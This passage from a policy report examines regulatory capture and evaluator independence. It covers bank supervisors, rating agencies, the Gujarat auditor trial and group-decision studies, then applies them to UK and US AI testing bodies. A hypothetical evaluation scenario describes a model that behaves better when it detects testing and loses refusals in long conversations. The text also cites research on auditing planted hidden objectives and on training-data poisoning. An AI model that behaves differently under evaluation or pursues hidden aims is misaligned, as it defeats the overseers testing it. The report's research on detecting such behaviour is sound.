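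Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and state supervisors then reversed some of the downgrades. Banks also reported more bad loans when a federal supervisor was in charge. Bank failures were more common in states whose supervisors were especially lenient relative to federal ones. This last finding is the weakest, because those states may have had riskier banks or weaker economies to begin with.

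Agarwal and colleagues looked for the cause of state supervisors' leniency and found no support for the revolving door as an explanation. Lucca and colleagues report that state supervisors who gave harsher ratings were more likely to move to the private sector. The leniency had more to do with concern for the local economy and, to some extent, with smaller budgets. That concern could still be capture by a local interest, or a defensible view of what state residents wanted from their banks.

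Alternation let a tougher agency examine the same bank a year or so later and let researchers measure the gap between the two agencies, though it did not make the lenient one strict. Oversight bodies for AI could make a similar comparison at little expense. If two institutes took turns testing a developer's models on a schedule that nobody could change, a lasting difference in their findings would show that one was more lenient. The comparison would not reveal a danger that both had missed, and it would be harder than comparing bank examiners because each new model is different from the last.

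### Who pays for the judgement

Rotation replaces the person making a judgment but usually doesn't change how the work is paid for. Bond ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay, offer an unusual chance to study the effect of changing that. Until about 1970, American rating agencies sold their ratings to investors. Moody's then began to charge the companies that issued the bonds, but its rival Standard and Poor's kept charging investors for corporate bond ratings until 1974.

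John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), compared the ratings that Moody's and Standard and Poor's gave to the same bonds. When only Moody's charged issuers, Standard and Poor's gave lower ratings. After Standard and Poor's started charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Comparing ratings of the same bonds rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, that companies had become safer. The increase was concentrated in bonds whose issuers would pay high fees or had weak credit, where the conflict of interest was greatest.

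This is strong evidence that the issuer-pays model raised ratings, but higher ratings are not necessarily wrong. Standard and Poor's may have rated companies too low before, or may have learned more from them once they were its clients. The evidence also comes from a single agency that changed its payment model once, during a recession. A randomised trial in India, in which researchers changed who chose and paid factories' pollution auditors, gives firmer evidence about accuracy.

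The most damaging ratings came in the years before 2008, when agencies gave their top rating, AAA, to large numbers of securities built from American mortgages. The official inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded. A handful of banks created most of these securities and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked a rating. An agency would lose little business by offending an ordinary company, because such companies issue bonds only now and then.

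Issuer-pays was not the only cause of the agencies' mistakes. The agencies also assumed that house prices would not fall nationwide, so they badly underestimated how many borrowers would default together. Many others with no fee at stake, including investors, regulators and the IMF, believed the same thing. An agency that charged investors might well have used the same model and made the same mistake.

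John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang (2012) separated the two explanations, at least in part. They compared a leading agency's final ratings of 916 complex securities, many of them built from mortgages, with the output of the agency's own model. The agency often departed from its model in the issuer's favour, giving the AAA rating to a larger share of the security. The adjustments were largest where the model supported the smallest AAA share, and the securities with the largest adjustments were later downgraded the most. A faulty model does not explain why staff overrode it in one direction. But the study had no comparable group of agencies paid by investors, so it could not measure how much of the inflation the fees caused.

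More competition between rating agencies can make ratings less reliable when the companies being rated choose the agency. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) studied the growth of a third credit rating agency, Fitch, which took business from Moody's and Standard and Poor's at different rates in different industries. Where Fitch grew most, the older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. The result is only suggestive, because Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that were changing for other reasons. It is still a warning for states that plan to license several independent verification organizations (IVOs) and let developers choose among them.

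Competition from an agency that issuers do not pay seems to have the opposite effect. Han Xia (2014) compared Standard and Poor's ratings of companies before and after Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors, started to rate them. The ratings followed credit risk more closely afterwards, perhaps because an obvious disagreement would have embarrassed Standard and Poor's. Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, so it is harder to tell whether its coverage caused the change. Being paid by investors does not guarantee good conduct either. In 2013 Egan-Jones accepted an 18-month ban from rating certain securities in an official capacity, after the SEC accused it of exaggerating its experience when it applied for registration.

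AI evaluators have very few possible clients, which makes them more like the agencies that rated mortgage securities than those that rated ordinary companies. An accounting firm with a thousand equal clients loses 0.1 per cent of its income if one leaves, but an evaluator with five loses 20 per cent. Even an evaluator that takes no money can lose access to a developer's models. Egan-Jones could work largely from public accounts and market prices, but an outside evaluator has no equivalent source of information about unreleased models. Somebody other than the developer would have to guarantee access to them before such an evaluator could act as a check on the paid ones.

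## Experiments on auditors and on group decisions

In an experiment, researchers can randomly assign people to different working arrangements, which most studies of regulators' careers could not do. A large field experiment in India changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories. Psychologists have run many smaller experiments, mostly with students, on how taking a client's side affects judgement and why groups overlook what some of their members know.

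### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution control board. Auditors had to requalify every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years running, and the board could disqualify anyone who filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently skipped some measurements.

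Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different arrangement. They drew lots among 633 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, then removed those that turned out not to need an audit. This left 233 plants under new rules and 240 under the old ones. The new rules, which ran for two years, had four parts:

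1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors who came closest to the engineers' readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

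Towards the end, the engineers also re-checked some plants under the old rules, whose auditors did not expect it. Those auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

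The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 per cent but did not end them. Auditors still reported 39 per cent of smoke readings as just below the limit, while the engineers found only 14 per cent in that range.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once (15 of the 34 firms in the second year). These firms reported more violations at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms. Choosing evaluators for their integrity may therefore achieve less than changing who hires them and who checks their work. The old rules limited each auditor to three years per plant, but this had not kept reports honest because the plant still chose the next auditor.

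About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. According to the board's files, it seldom threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity if they were less than 50 per cent over a limit, but it did so more than 70 per cent of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to punish the violations they revealed. The average reduction also depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 per cent of readings.

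In any year, about three in ten plants filed no audit, and the new rules did not change this. Under the old rules, the plants that did not file seem to have included especially dirty ones. Independent auditors cannot report on a company that avoids being audited, and in late 2026 most frontier AI developers could still legally avoid it.

### Why the trial cannot show which part worked

Every plant under the new rules got all four measures, so the trial measures only their combined effect. It can't show whether, for example, surprise re-checks or random assignment produced the whole effect. Testing every combination of the four measures would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each, and Duflo and colleagues judged their sample too small to test the measures separately.

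There is some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. These payments began only in the second year, and reported pollution at the plants under the new rules then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. Actual pollution at those plants was probably falling, so auditors had apparently become more honest. But the payments began at the same time for everyone under the new rules, so anything else that changed for them then could have caused the rise. There is also tentative evidence that re-checks helped. After an unexpected re-check, auditors became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised it could happen again.

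The parts may also work only in combination. Auditors who are paid more but never checked can keep the extra money without doing better work. Where plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business even if someone re-checks a few readings. An auditor who is assigned by the state but paid less than the audit costs still has a reason to skip the measurements. Duflo and colleagues cite Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky's study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. A government that adopted only the central fund, as some proposals for AI evaluators would, could not count on Gujarat's results.

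The bonus also avoids a problem with Laffont and Tirole's reward for proof, which could encourage alarming reports when the evidence is a matter of judgement. In Gujarat, auditors earned the bonus when their readings came close to a second measurement, whether that measurement was high or low. Duflo and colleagues estimate the costs of the new arrangement at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, though they call the figures far from definitive. They also warn that the results could fade over time, for instance if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

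### How taking a client's side affects judgement

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If so, penalties and bonuses will have less effect on this bias than on invented readings, because people cannot correct a bias they do not notice, whereas an auditor who invents a reading presumably knows it is false.

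Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this idea in three experiments. The first used 139 auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms. Each auditor read five cases in which a company had stretched the accounting rules. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those working for the investor. The auditors' years of experience made no difference to their answers.

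The effect is modest, and when the auditors valued the disputed items themselves, the two groups did not differ significantly. But these auditors had good reason to be careful. They had all come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

For the second experiment, Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people through newspapers and campus flyers. They formed groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and one adviser for each, and gave everyone the same information about a small company. The advisers first recommended a price to their clients. They then gave the experimenters a private valuation, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of the $14 million figure chosen by a panel of professors.

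On average, the sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. When the researchers asked the advisers how far their role had shifted their estimates, the two sides' average answers accounted for only about $1 million of that $7.8 million gap. Private valuations did not differ significantly between advisers who received a flat fee, those who earned more if their client got a better price, and those who hoped for further work from the client.

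In the third experiment, every adviser received a flat fee, and the researchers varied how well advisers knew their clients. Some advisers never met their clients, some sat beside them, and others first chatted with them for a few minutes. The sellers' advisers again gave much higher private valuations than the buyers' advisers ($16.5 million against $11.3 million), and knowing the client better had no significant effect. The last two experiments each had only 56 advisers across six conditions, so these experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect of money or friendship. A few minutes of conversation is also a poor stand-in for the years an evaluator might spend with one developer.

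Moore and colleagues accept that advisers may have repeated their public position in private just to look consistent. That would hardly reassure an oversight body, because an evaluator who has already told a developer that its model looks safe might stick to that view for the same reason.

These results seem to conflict with the Gujarat trial, where changing the incentives made reports much more accurate. The type of work may explain the difference. An auditor who reports a reading of 140 when the instrument shows 300 is lying, and pay and re-checks can deter lying. Valuing a company requires judgement, and a small bonus for accuracy did not remove the bias in the valuations. Under the new rules in Gujarat, the plants also did not choose their auditors, so the auditors had less reason to take the plants' side.

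In model evaluation, a second team can check whether an evaluator ran a test and what the score was. It is much harder to check a judgement that the score means a novice could not build a weapon with the model's help, so that judgement is better left to someone who has never advised the developer.

Many professions deal with conflicts of interest by disclosing them. The findings of Moore and colleagues suggest that disclosure has limits, although they did not test it. Readers of a disclosure need to know how much to discount the advice, and advisers who greatly underestimate their own bias cannot tell them. Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested disclosure in an experiment published in 2005. Advisers helped other people guess the value of coins in a jar, and some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. Those who had to disclose this incentive gave even more inflated advice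 than those who did not, and the guessers did not discount it enough. Disclosure may have made the advisers feel free to exaggerate. Professional evaluators have reputations to protect and might behave better than strangers in a one-off game. Researchers still need disclosure, because they cannot compare paid and unpaid evaluators without knowing who paid for each evaluation.

### Facts that only one member knows

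Suppose three evaluators must decide whether to approve a model. All three know that it refuses direct requests for weapons advice and that it scored poorly on a test of hacking ability. One of them also knows that it stops refusing in long conversations. Another knows that a little extra training removes the refusals, and the third knows that it behaves better when it detects that it is being tested. If every fact counts equally, each evaluator has two reasons to approve the model and one to reject it, so all three would approve. Together they have two reasons to approve and three to reject.

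Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. The group could find the better answer by sharing what its members know, but facts that everyone knows are more likely to come up because more people can mention them. If each evaluator has a 40 per cent chance of mentioning any fact he or she knows, a fact known to all three will come up 78 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78), and a fact known to only one will come up 40 per cent of the time. The three warnings, each known to only one evaluator, will all come up in only about 6 per cent of meetings (0.4³ = 0.064).

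*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) introduced the hidden profile design with groups of four people who chose between candidates in a mock election. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports that 83 per cent of groups chose the best candidate when everyone had all the information, but only 18 per cent did when the information was split up as a hidden profile.

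Other researchers have repeated this result many times. In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of more than 3,000 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups decided better when they mentioned more of the facts that only one member had known. It made no difference whether they met in person or communicated by computer. In *Information pooling* (1998), Winquist and Larson had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time discussing what everyone already knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

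Mentioning a fact may not be enough, because people give more weight to facts that support the choice they have already made. By one experimental estimate, this tendency alone would lead almost half of groups to the wrong answer even if their members shared every fact.

Researchers design hidden profiles so that the shared facts favor the wrong choice. The experiments show how groups behave in that situation, but not how often real groups face it. An AI evaluation panel might face it fairly often if the developer briefs all the members together. The developer would then supply most of the shared facts, and facts unfavorable to the developer would be in the notes of the individual evaluators who found them.

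### Appointed and genuine dissenters

Janis advised groups to appoint someone to argue the opposite case. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that an appointed devil's advocate could replace someone who really disagreed. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, about how much compensation an injured person should get. Each participant favoured a low sum and learned that two other people agreed. A third person either agreed as well or argued for a high sum. Some participants believed the dissenter really held this view, while others knew that the experimenter had asked the dissenter to argue for it. In both cases the dissenter used the same arguments, which the researchers had written in advance.

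Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly came up with more support for their original view, while genuine dissent led people to think more widely. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a genuine dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one who participants knew privately agreed with the assigned position, one who they knew disagreed with it, and one whose view they did not know. The researchers measured the number and quality of participants' solutions, and the genuine dissenter produced better results than all three advocates. But compensation cases have no correct answer, so neither experiment shows that genuine dissent makes decisions more accurate.

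In 2002 Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey ran a similar comparison with employees and managers from companies and public bodies. Some groups of three agreed at the start and others did not, and some of each kind used a devil's advocate. Groups tended to look for information that supported the option they already preferred. Genuine disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. The study measured which information the groups sought, and differences in that may not have changed the quality of their decisions.

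In a 2006 study, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested the accuracy of group decisions with a hidden profile. Groups of three students chose a pilot for an airline from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only some of these points: three good and three bad for the best candidate, and four good and two bad for each of the others. The researchers asked each student for a first choice and formed the groups based on the answers. They told every group that its members had different information and that one candidate was clearly the best.

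| What group members favoured before the discussion | Groups that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, but nobody favoured the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one member favoured the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had all the information from the start | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when every member initially favoured the wrong candidate. The groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for the like-minded groups, and mentioned 71 per cent of the available facts instead of 54 per cent. One like-minded group mentioned no facts. Its members said whom they preferred, found that they agreed and chose him. Groups in which one member disagreed with the other two did no better or worse in their final choice than groups in which all three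 favoured different candidates.

The benefit of disagreement when nobody favours the best candidate is less certain than the table suggests, because it only just reached statistical significance. The researchers also had to form groups based on opinions students already held, rather than assign opinions at random. Stasser and Titus tried to create disagreement in 1985 and found no benefit. Their groups with conflicting information chose the best candidate 12 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the rest. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think the way Stasser and Titus divided the information did not reliably produce disagreement.

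Appointed devil's advocates seem to be better than nothing. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews which found that devil's advocacy and similar techniques improved group decisions. They caution that the benefit might come from the structured discussion and that the dissent itself might add little. An oversight body would probably do better to recruit someone who already doubts a developer's claims than to ask a colleague to pretend to doubt them.

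The last row of the table suggests that giving every member all the evidence at the start is an even simpler remedy. Members can still judge independently if each writes down their findings before seeing anyone else's. They could then circulate all the findings before forming their verdicts. None of these experiments tested that sequence, but it would make it harder for a group to settle on its first preference before hearing what each member knows.

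### Mixed membership

Mixed panels might have more of this useful disagreement. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups identify the suspect in a criminal case. When everyone had the same clues, groups of strangers did best. When members held different clues, groups of acquaintances did best, as did groups of two acquaintances and a stranger. Strangers tended to add up their separate opinions, while acquaintances pooled what they knew. The experiment gives some support to adding an outsider to an established team, but not to filling a panel with strangers. It also complicates Janis's view of cohesion, since people may find it easier to mention an odd fact among friends.

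Katherine Phillips, Katie Liljenquist and Margaret Neale tested the effect of an outsider in 2009. Three members of the same American fraternity or sorority began work on a murder mystery, and a fourth person joined them after five minutes. Groups joined by someone from a different fraternity or sorority found the right suspect about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for groups joined by a fellow member. But the groups with an outsider felt less confident and thought their discussion had gone less well, so an oversight body that asked its staff whether mixed panels were working could easily get the wrong answer.

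Research on ordinary workplaces is much less encouraging. In 2024 Lukas Wallrich and colleagues combined results from 615 reports on diversity and team performance. Differences in demographic background, in job-related characteristics such as training, and in ways of thinking were all positively correlated with performance, but the average correlations were below 0.1, so each accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation between teams. Most of this work measured performance in general rather than the accuracy of judgements on technical evidence, but it does suggest that varied membership alone is unlikely to help much. In the experiments where differences between members did help, members worked on a shared problem with a definite answer, and the successful groups usually brought out information that others would have missed.

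### How far the results apply to panels that judge AI models

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied who hires, pays or works alongside the people who evaluate frontier AI models. Two studies come fairly close. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill, and the study did not examine pay or panel membership. It does show that researchers can test auditors by planting a flaw in a model and seeing who finds it.

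The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports on weeks of discussion between 11 people who were worried about AI catastrophes and 11 sceptics. Their typical estimates of the risk by 2100 barely moved, ending at about 20 per cent for the worried group and roughly 0.1 per cent for the sceptics. Disagreement helped the students choosing a pilot because each student had facts that the others lacked. It may help much less when people interpret much the same evidence differently, as they probably do in many arguments about AI risk.

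The use of students is a smaller problem than it might seem, because experts seem to be susceptible to the same effects. Moore and colleagues studied professional auditors, who were still influenced by whom they imagined working for. Caryn Christensen and colleagues (2000) gave medical teams a form of the hidden-profile task, in which each member saw a different video of the same patient. The teams' diagnoses were less accurate when the crucial information was split between members.

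The short length of the tasks is harder to correct for. Evaluators who work together for several weeks have more time to share what they know, and having to write a report may make them do so. But they also have more time to grow close to the developer and to become committed to an early conclusion. We cannot tell from the experiments which effect would be stronger.

Gujarat's re-checks worked because another engineer could take the same measurement a few days later. An AI institute could re-run an automated test in the same way, but nobody can directly measure whether a model would help a terrorist. Planted flaws could partly solve this problem, since whoever planted a flaw knows the right answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical contract, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. Evaluators who are good at finding planted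 flaws might still be poor at finding dangers that nobody had thought to plant.

Random assignment also requires a pool of qualified evaluators. Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms, and each audit took a small team about three days at the plant, spread over the year. AI has far fewer evaluators, and they need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when learning about a client is expensive. The Gujarat board could also close a plant, whereas most bodies that test AI models cannot stop a release.

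A trial with AI evaluators would be feasible if it used many small tasks instead of whole evaluations. Suppose evaluators miss 30 per cent of planted flaws when the developer chooses and pays them, and independent assignment would halve that rate. A trial would need about 120 tasks under each arrangement to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. CAISI had completed only about 40 evaluations by May 2026, too few for such a trial. But a few dozen evaluators could complete 240 short tasks within weeks, and the same trial could measure how often they all missed the same flaw.

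## Evidence on government bodies for AI

Nobody appears to have run such a trial yet. The evidence on government bodies for AI comes from interviews, counts of press reports, official documents and the bodies' published test results. Much of it is about companies' influence on AI policy in general, and only a little is about the judgement of the people who test models.

### How companies influence AI policy

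In 17 interviews, Wei and colleagues asked policy experts how AI companies influence American policy. The most common answer, which came up in 15 interviews, was agenda-setting, which means steering what officials discuss and how they think about it. Advocacy, such as lobbying and private dinners, came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control over the information officials receive in 9.

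Agenda-setting includes choosing how to measure harm, so it can affect even a body that only runs tests. A former congressional staffer told the researchers that companies like to argue "in the technical weeds", where they know the most, and compared this to disputing the military's plans with the military's own statistics. If an institute assesses a model with a benchmark that the model's developer designed, it can run the test honestly and still miss whatever the benchmark leaves out.

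Two of the interviews were with one current and one former congressional staffer, five were with researchers, and ten were with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Wei and colleagues did not contact anyone who was working for a developer of general-purpose models, so no one in the sample could describe the influence from the inside or dispute that it existed. They also showed interviewees a table of possible channels of influence before asking which mattered, which may have prompted some of the answers. No interviewee suggested that officials identified with the AI industry as American bank regulators had identified with finance, but in early 2024 there were hardly any AI regulators to observe.

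To reduce companies' influence, Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, funding that doesn't depend on industry, stricter ethics rules, and access for outside groups before anyone drafts a law. Most of the experts doubted that transparency would be enough by itself, and many thought that little could be done about cultural capture. One pointed out that government ethics offices check conflicts of interest less rigorously in AI than in older industries because they don't know what jobs at AI companies involve, which would be fairly easy to fix.

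### Counting capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to count how often companies use such tactics. They searched 100 news articles for 27 "capture mechanisms", from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what a product can do, and found 249 instances.

The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from about 100 that colleagues had shared in a private forum. They found the other 75 by searching for news around four events: AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. From the 24,629 results, they kept only Reuters articles, filtered those by words in the title such as company names and "antitrust", picked out 181 that looked relevant and sampled 75.

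| | 25 articles from the forum | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Instances found | 79 | 170 |
| Instances per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles that mention lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles that mention the revolving door | 24% | 5% |
| Articles with no capture mechanism | 0 | 11 |

Lobbying was more than ten times as common in the forum articles, which colleagues had shared because they dealt with capture. The choice of events probably raised the Reuters figures too, since companies lobby hardest when governments are negotiating a law or hosting a summit. The Reuters articles from early 2025 contained about three mechanisms each, compared with two in the earlier periods. Companies may have become more aggressive, but the increase could also reflect what Reuters chose to cover in the first months of a new American administration.

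Even a perfect sample of articles would not measure capture. A widely reported episode can add to the count several times, while a threat that an official never mentions to a journalist adds nothing. Some of the mechanisms need not involve a regulator. For instance, the study counts a company's breach of copyright law as a mechanism of capture, even if no official went easy on the company. Carpenter and Moss would also want evidence that policy moved away from the public interest, which the study did not look for.

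The coding also involved a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. For 35 articles, they had none in common. They settled their differences by discussion, but another pair of readers might have agreed on a different list.

Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. They still conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, which their counts alone can't support. The study is more useful as a source of cases to investigate. They found ten prominent examples of the revolving door, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, an official owned part of a company while in office.

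### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-funded of the government testing bodies. A column in Mint puts its budget at about £66 million a year, roughly nine times the $10 million its American counterpart gets. Taxpayers fund it, although Anthropic and OpenAI have contributed to the Alignment Project, a research grant programme that AISI leads.

According to its website, the AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers can change its remit without passing a law. They did so in February 2025, when they replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The department also tries to attract AI investment, and announced a cooperation agreement with Anthropic on the day of the name change. Japan's nuclear safety agency likewise belonged to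 a ministry that promoted the industry. But the institute grants no licences, so a company has less to gain from its leniency.

AISI has more than 100 technical staff, who come from universities, intelligence agencies, AI safety organisations, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its longtime chief technology officer, led governance work at OpenAI. Adam Beaumont, who became director in 2025, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

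Many of these people took a pay cut. AISI has advertised research posts at about £65,000 to £145,000 a year, and developers pay senior researchers several times that. People who accept the lower salary presumably care about more than money. But the pay gap makes a later job at a developer more valuable, and in Laffont and Tirole's model that increases what the public must offer to get honest reports.

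As civil servants, AISI's staff have to declare private interests that might conflict with their work. The government can also delay a job they want to take after leaving, or attach conditions to it, for up to two years for senior officials. Parliamentary committees have long complained that these rules are hard to enforce. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute, said that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. In October 2025, more than a year after he stopped being prime minister, he became a part-time adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic. He said he would give the pay to charity. He no longer had any control over AISI, so the appointments are not evidence about its work, but they are an example of the close ties between politicians and AI developers.

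AISI also does research with the companies it tests. It has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and in 2025 its staff and Anthropic researchers published a study of how attackers could corrupt a model's training data. Through joint research, evaluators learn how models work and gain some influence over how developers make them safer. But it also creates the kind of working relationships that Kwak thought made bank regulators reluctant to disappoint bankers.

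Developers give AISI access voluntarily, and in September 2026 this arrangement partly broke down. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined, for the second time in a month, to submit a model. The White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). AISI published a letter saying Anthropic had told it that no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model.

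In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list them all. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him as saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". So another country's government can interrupt AISI's work, even if AISI and the developer both want it to continue.

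AISI's leaders are close to their own government too. In September Leung became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Holding both posts should help AISI's findings reach ministers quickly, but it may also make it awkward for AISI to publish results that contradict a policy its vice-chair helped to shape. On 30 November AISI's directors published an open letter to the Prime Minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Civil servants usually advise ministers in private, so a public letter suggests that AISI has more freedom to speak than its place in a department implies. But the letter may not have embarrassed the Prime Minister, who said the same day that AI had reached a "tipping point".

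### The American center

The federal testing center, CAISI, has a much smaller budget and has been more exposed to political change. In March 2025, Wired reported that researchers working with the center had received new instructions that dropped references to "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and asked them to reduce "ideological bias". When the Trump administration renamed the center in June 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation.

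The center calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, takes this as a sign that the center is not an independent evaluator, and argues that its security tests may be rigorous but are not free of industry influence. She has good reason to worry, because the center depends on voluntary agreements with the companies it tests. But an agency can be a point of contact for the people it oversees and still judge them independently, as a tax office does with taxpayers. Hatheway does not describe a test that the center changed or dropped for a developer.

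Its staff have faced suspicion from several directions. In March 2024 VentureBeat, citing anonymous sources, reported that some employees of the center's parent agency objected to the expected appointment of Paul Christiano because of his ties to effective altruism. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded the non-profit from which the evaluator METR grew, became the institute's head of AI safety the following month. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic soon afterwards. Collin Burns, who had come from Anthropic, lasted four days. At least three senior people have therefore had close ties to developers or to the safety movement, though this doesn't show that any of them misjudged a model.

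American ethics law is fairly strict about such ties. Federal employees commit a crime if they take part in a matter that affects their own finances or those of a company they are negotiating with for a job. For a year after they join the government, they must normally stay out of specific matters involving a former employer unless their agency allows them to take part. These rules are hard to apply at a small center. If only two people understand how to test a certain kind of model and both have just left its developer, the center has to grant an exception or do without them.

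Federal pay adds to the shortage. Most civil servants can't earn more than about $200,000, while developers often offer research engineers over $300,000, not counting stock.

The center had completed 40 or more evaluations by May 2026 but has published few of them. In late 2024 it and the British institute jointly published their tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. In September 2025 it released a long evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and found them less capable than American models and much easier for attackers to hijack. Lutnick used the report to praise American AI. The findings may well be right, but publishing them took little courage, since they embarrassed a foreign rival and suited the administration.

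Selective publication can mislead even if every published report is accurate. Suppose a center tests 40 models, finds serious problems in ten and publishes only four reports, all on foreign models with problems. The public would not know about the other six bad results, or whether any of them concerned a model that millions of people use. The order to stop publishing assessments, which Transformer reported in June 2026, makes the center's record even harder to judge.

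### Staff paid by someone else

Outside organisations pay some of the people who work on AI policy in the American government. Federal law generally forbids this for employees of the executive branch but allows exceptions. For example, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets universities and certain non-profit organisations, but not companies, lend staff to an agency for two years, extendable by another two, and keep paying them.

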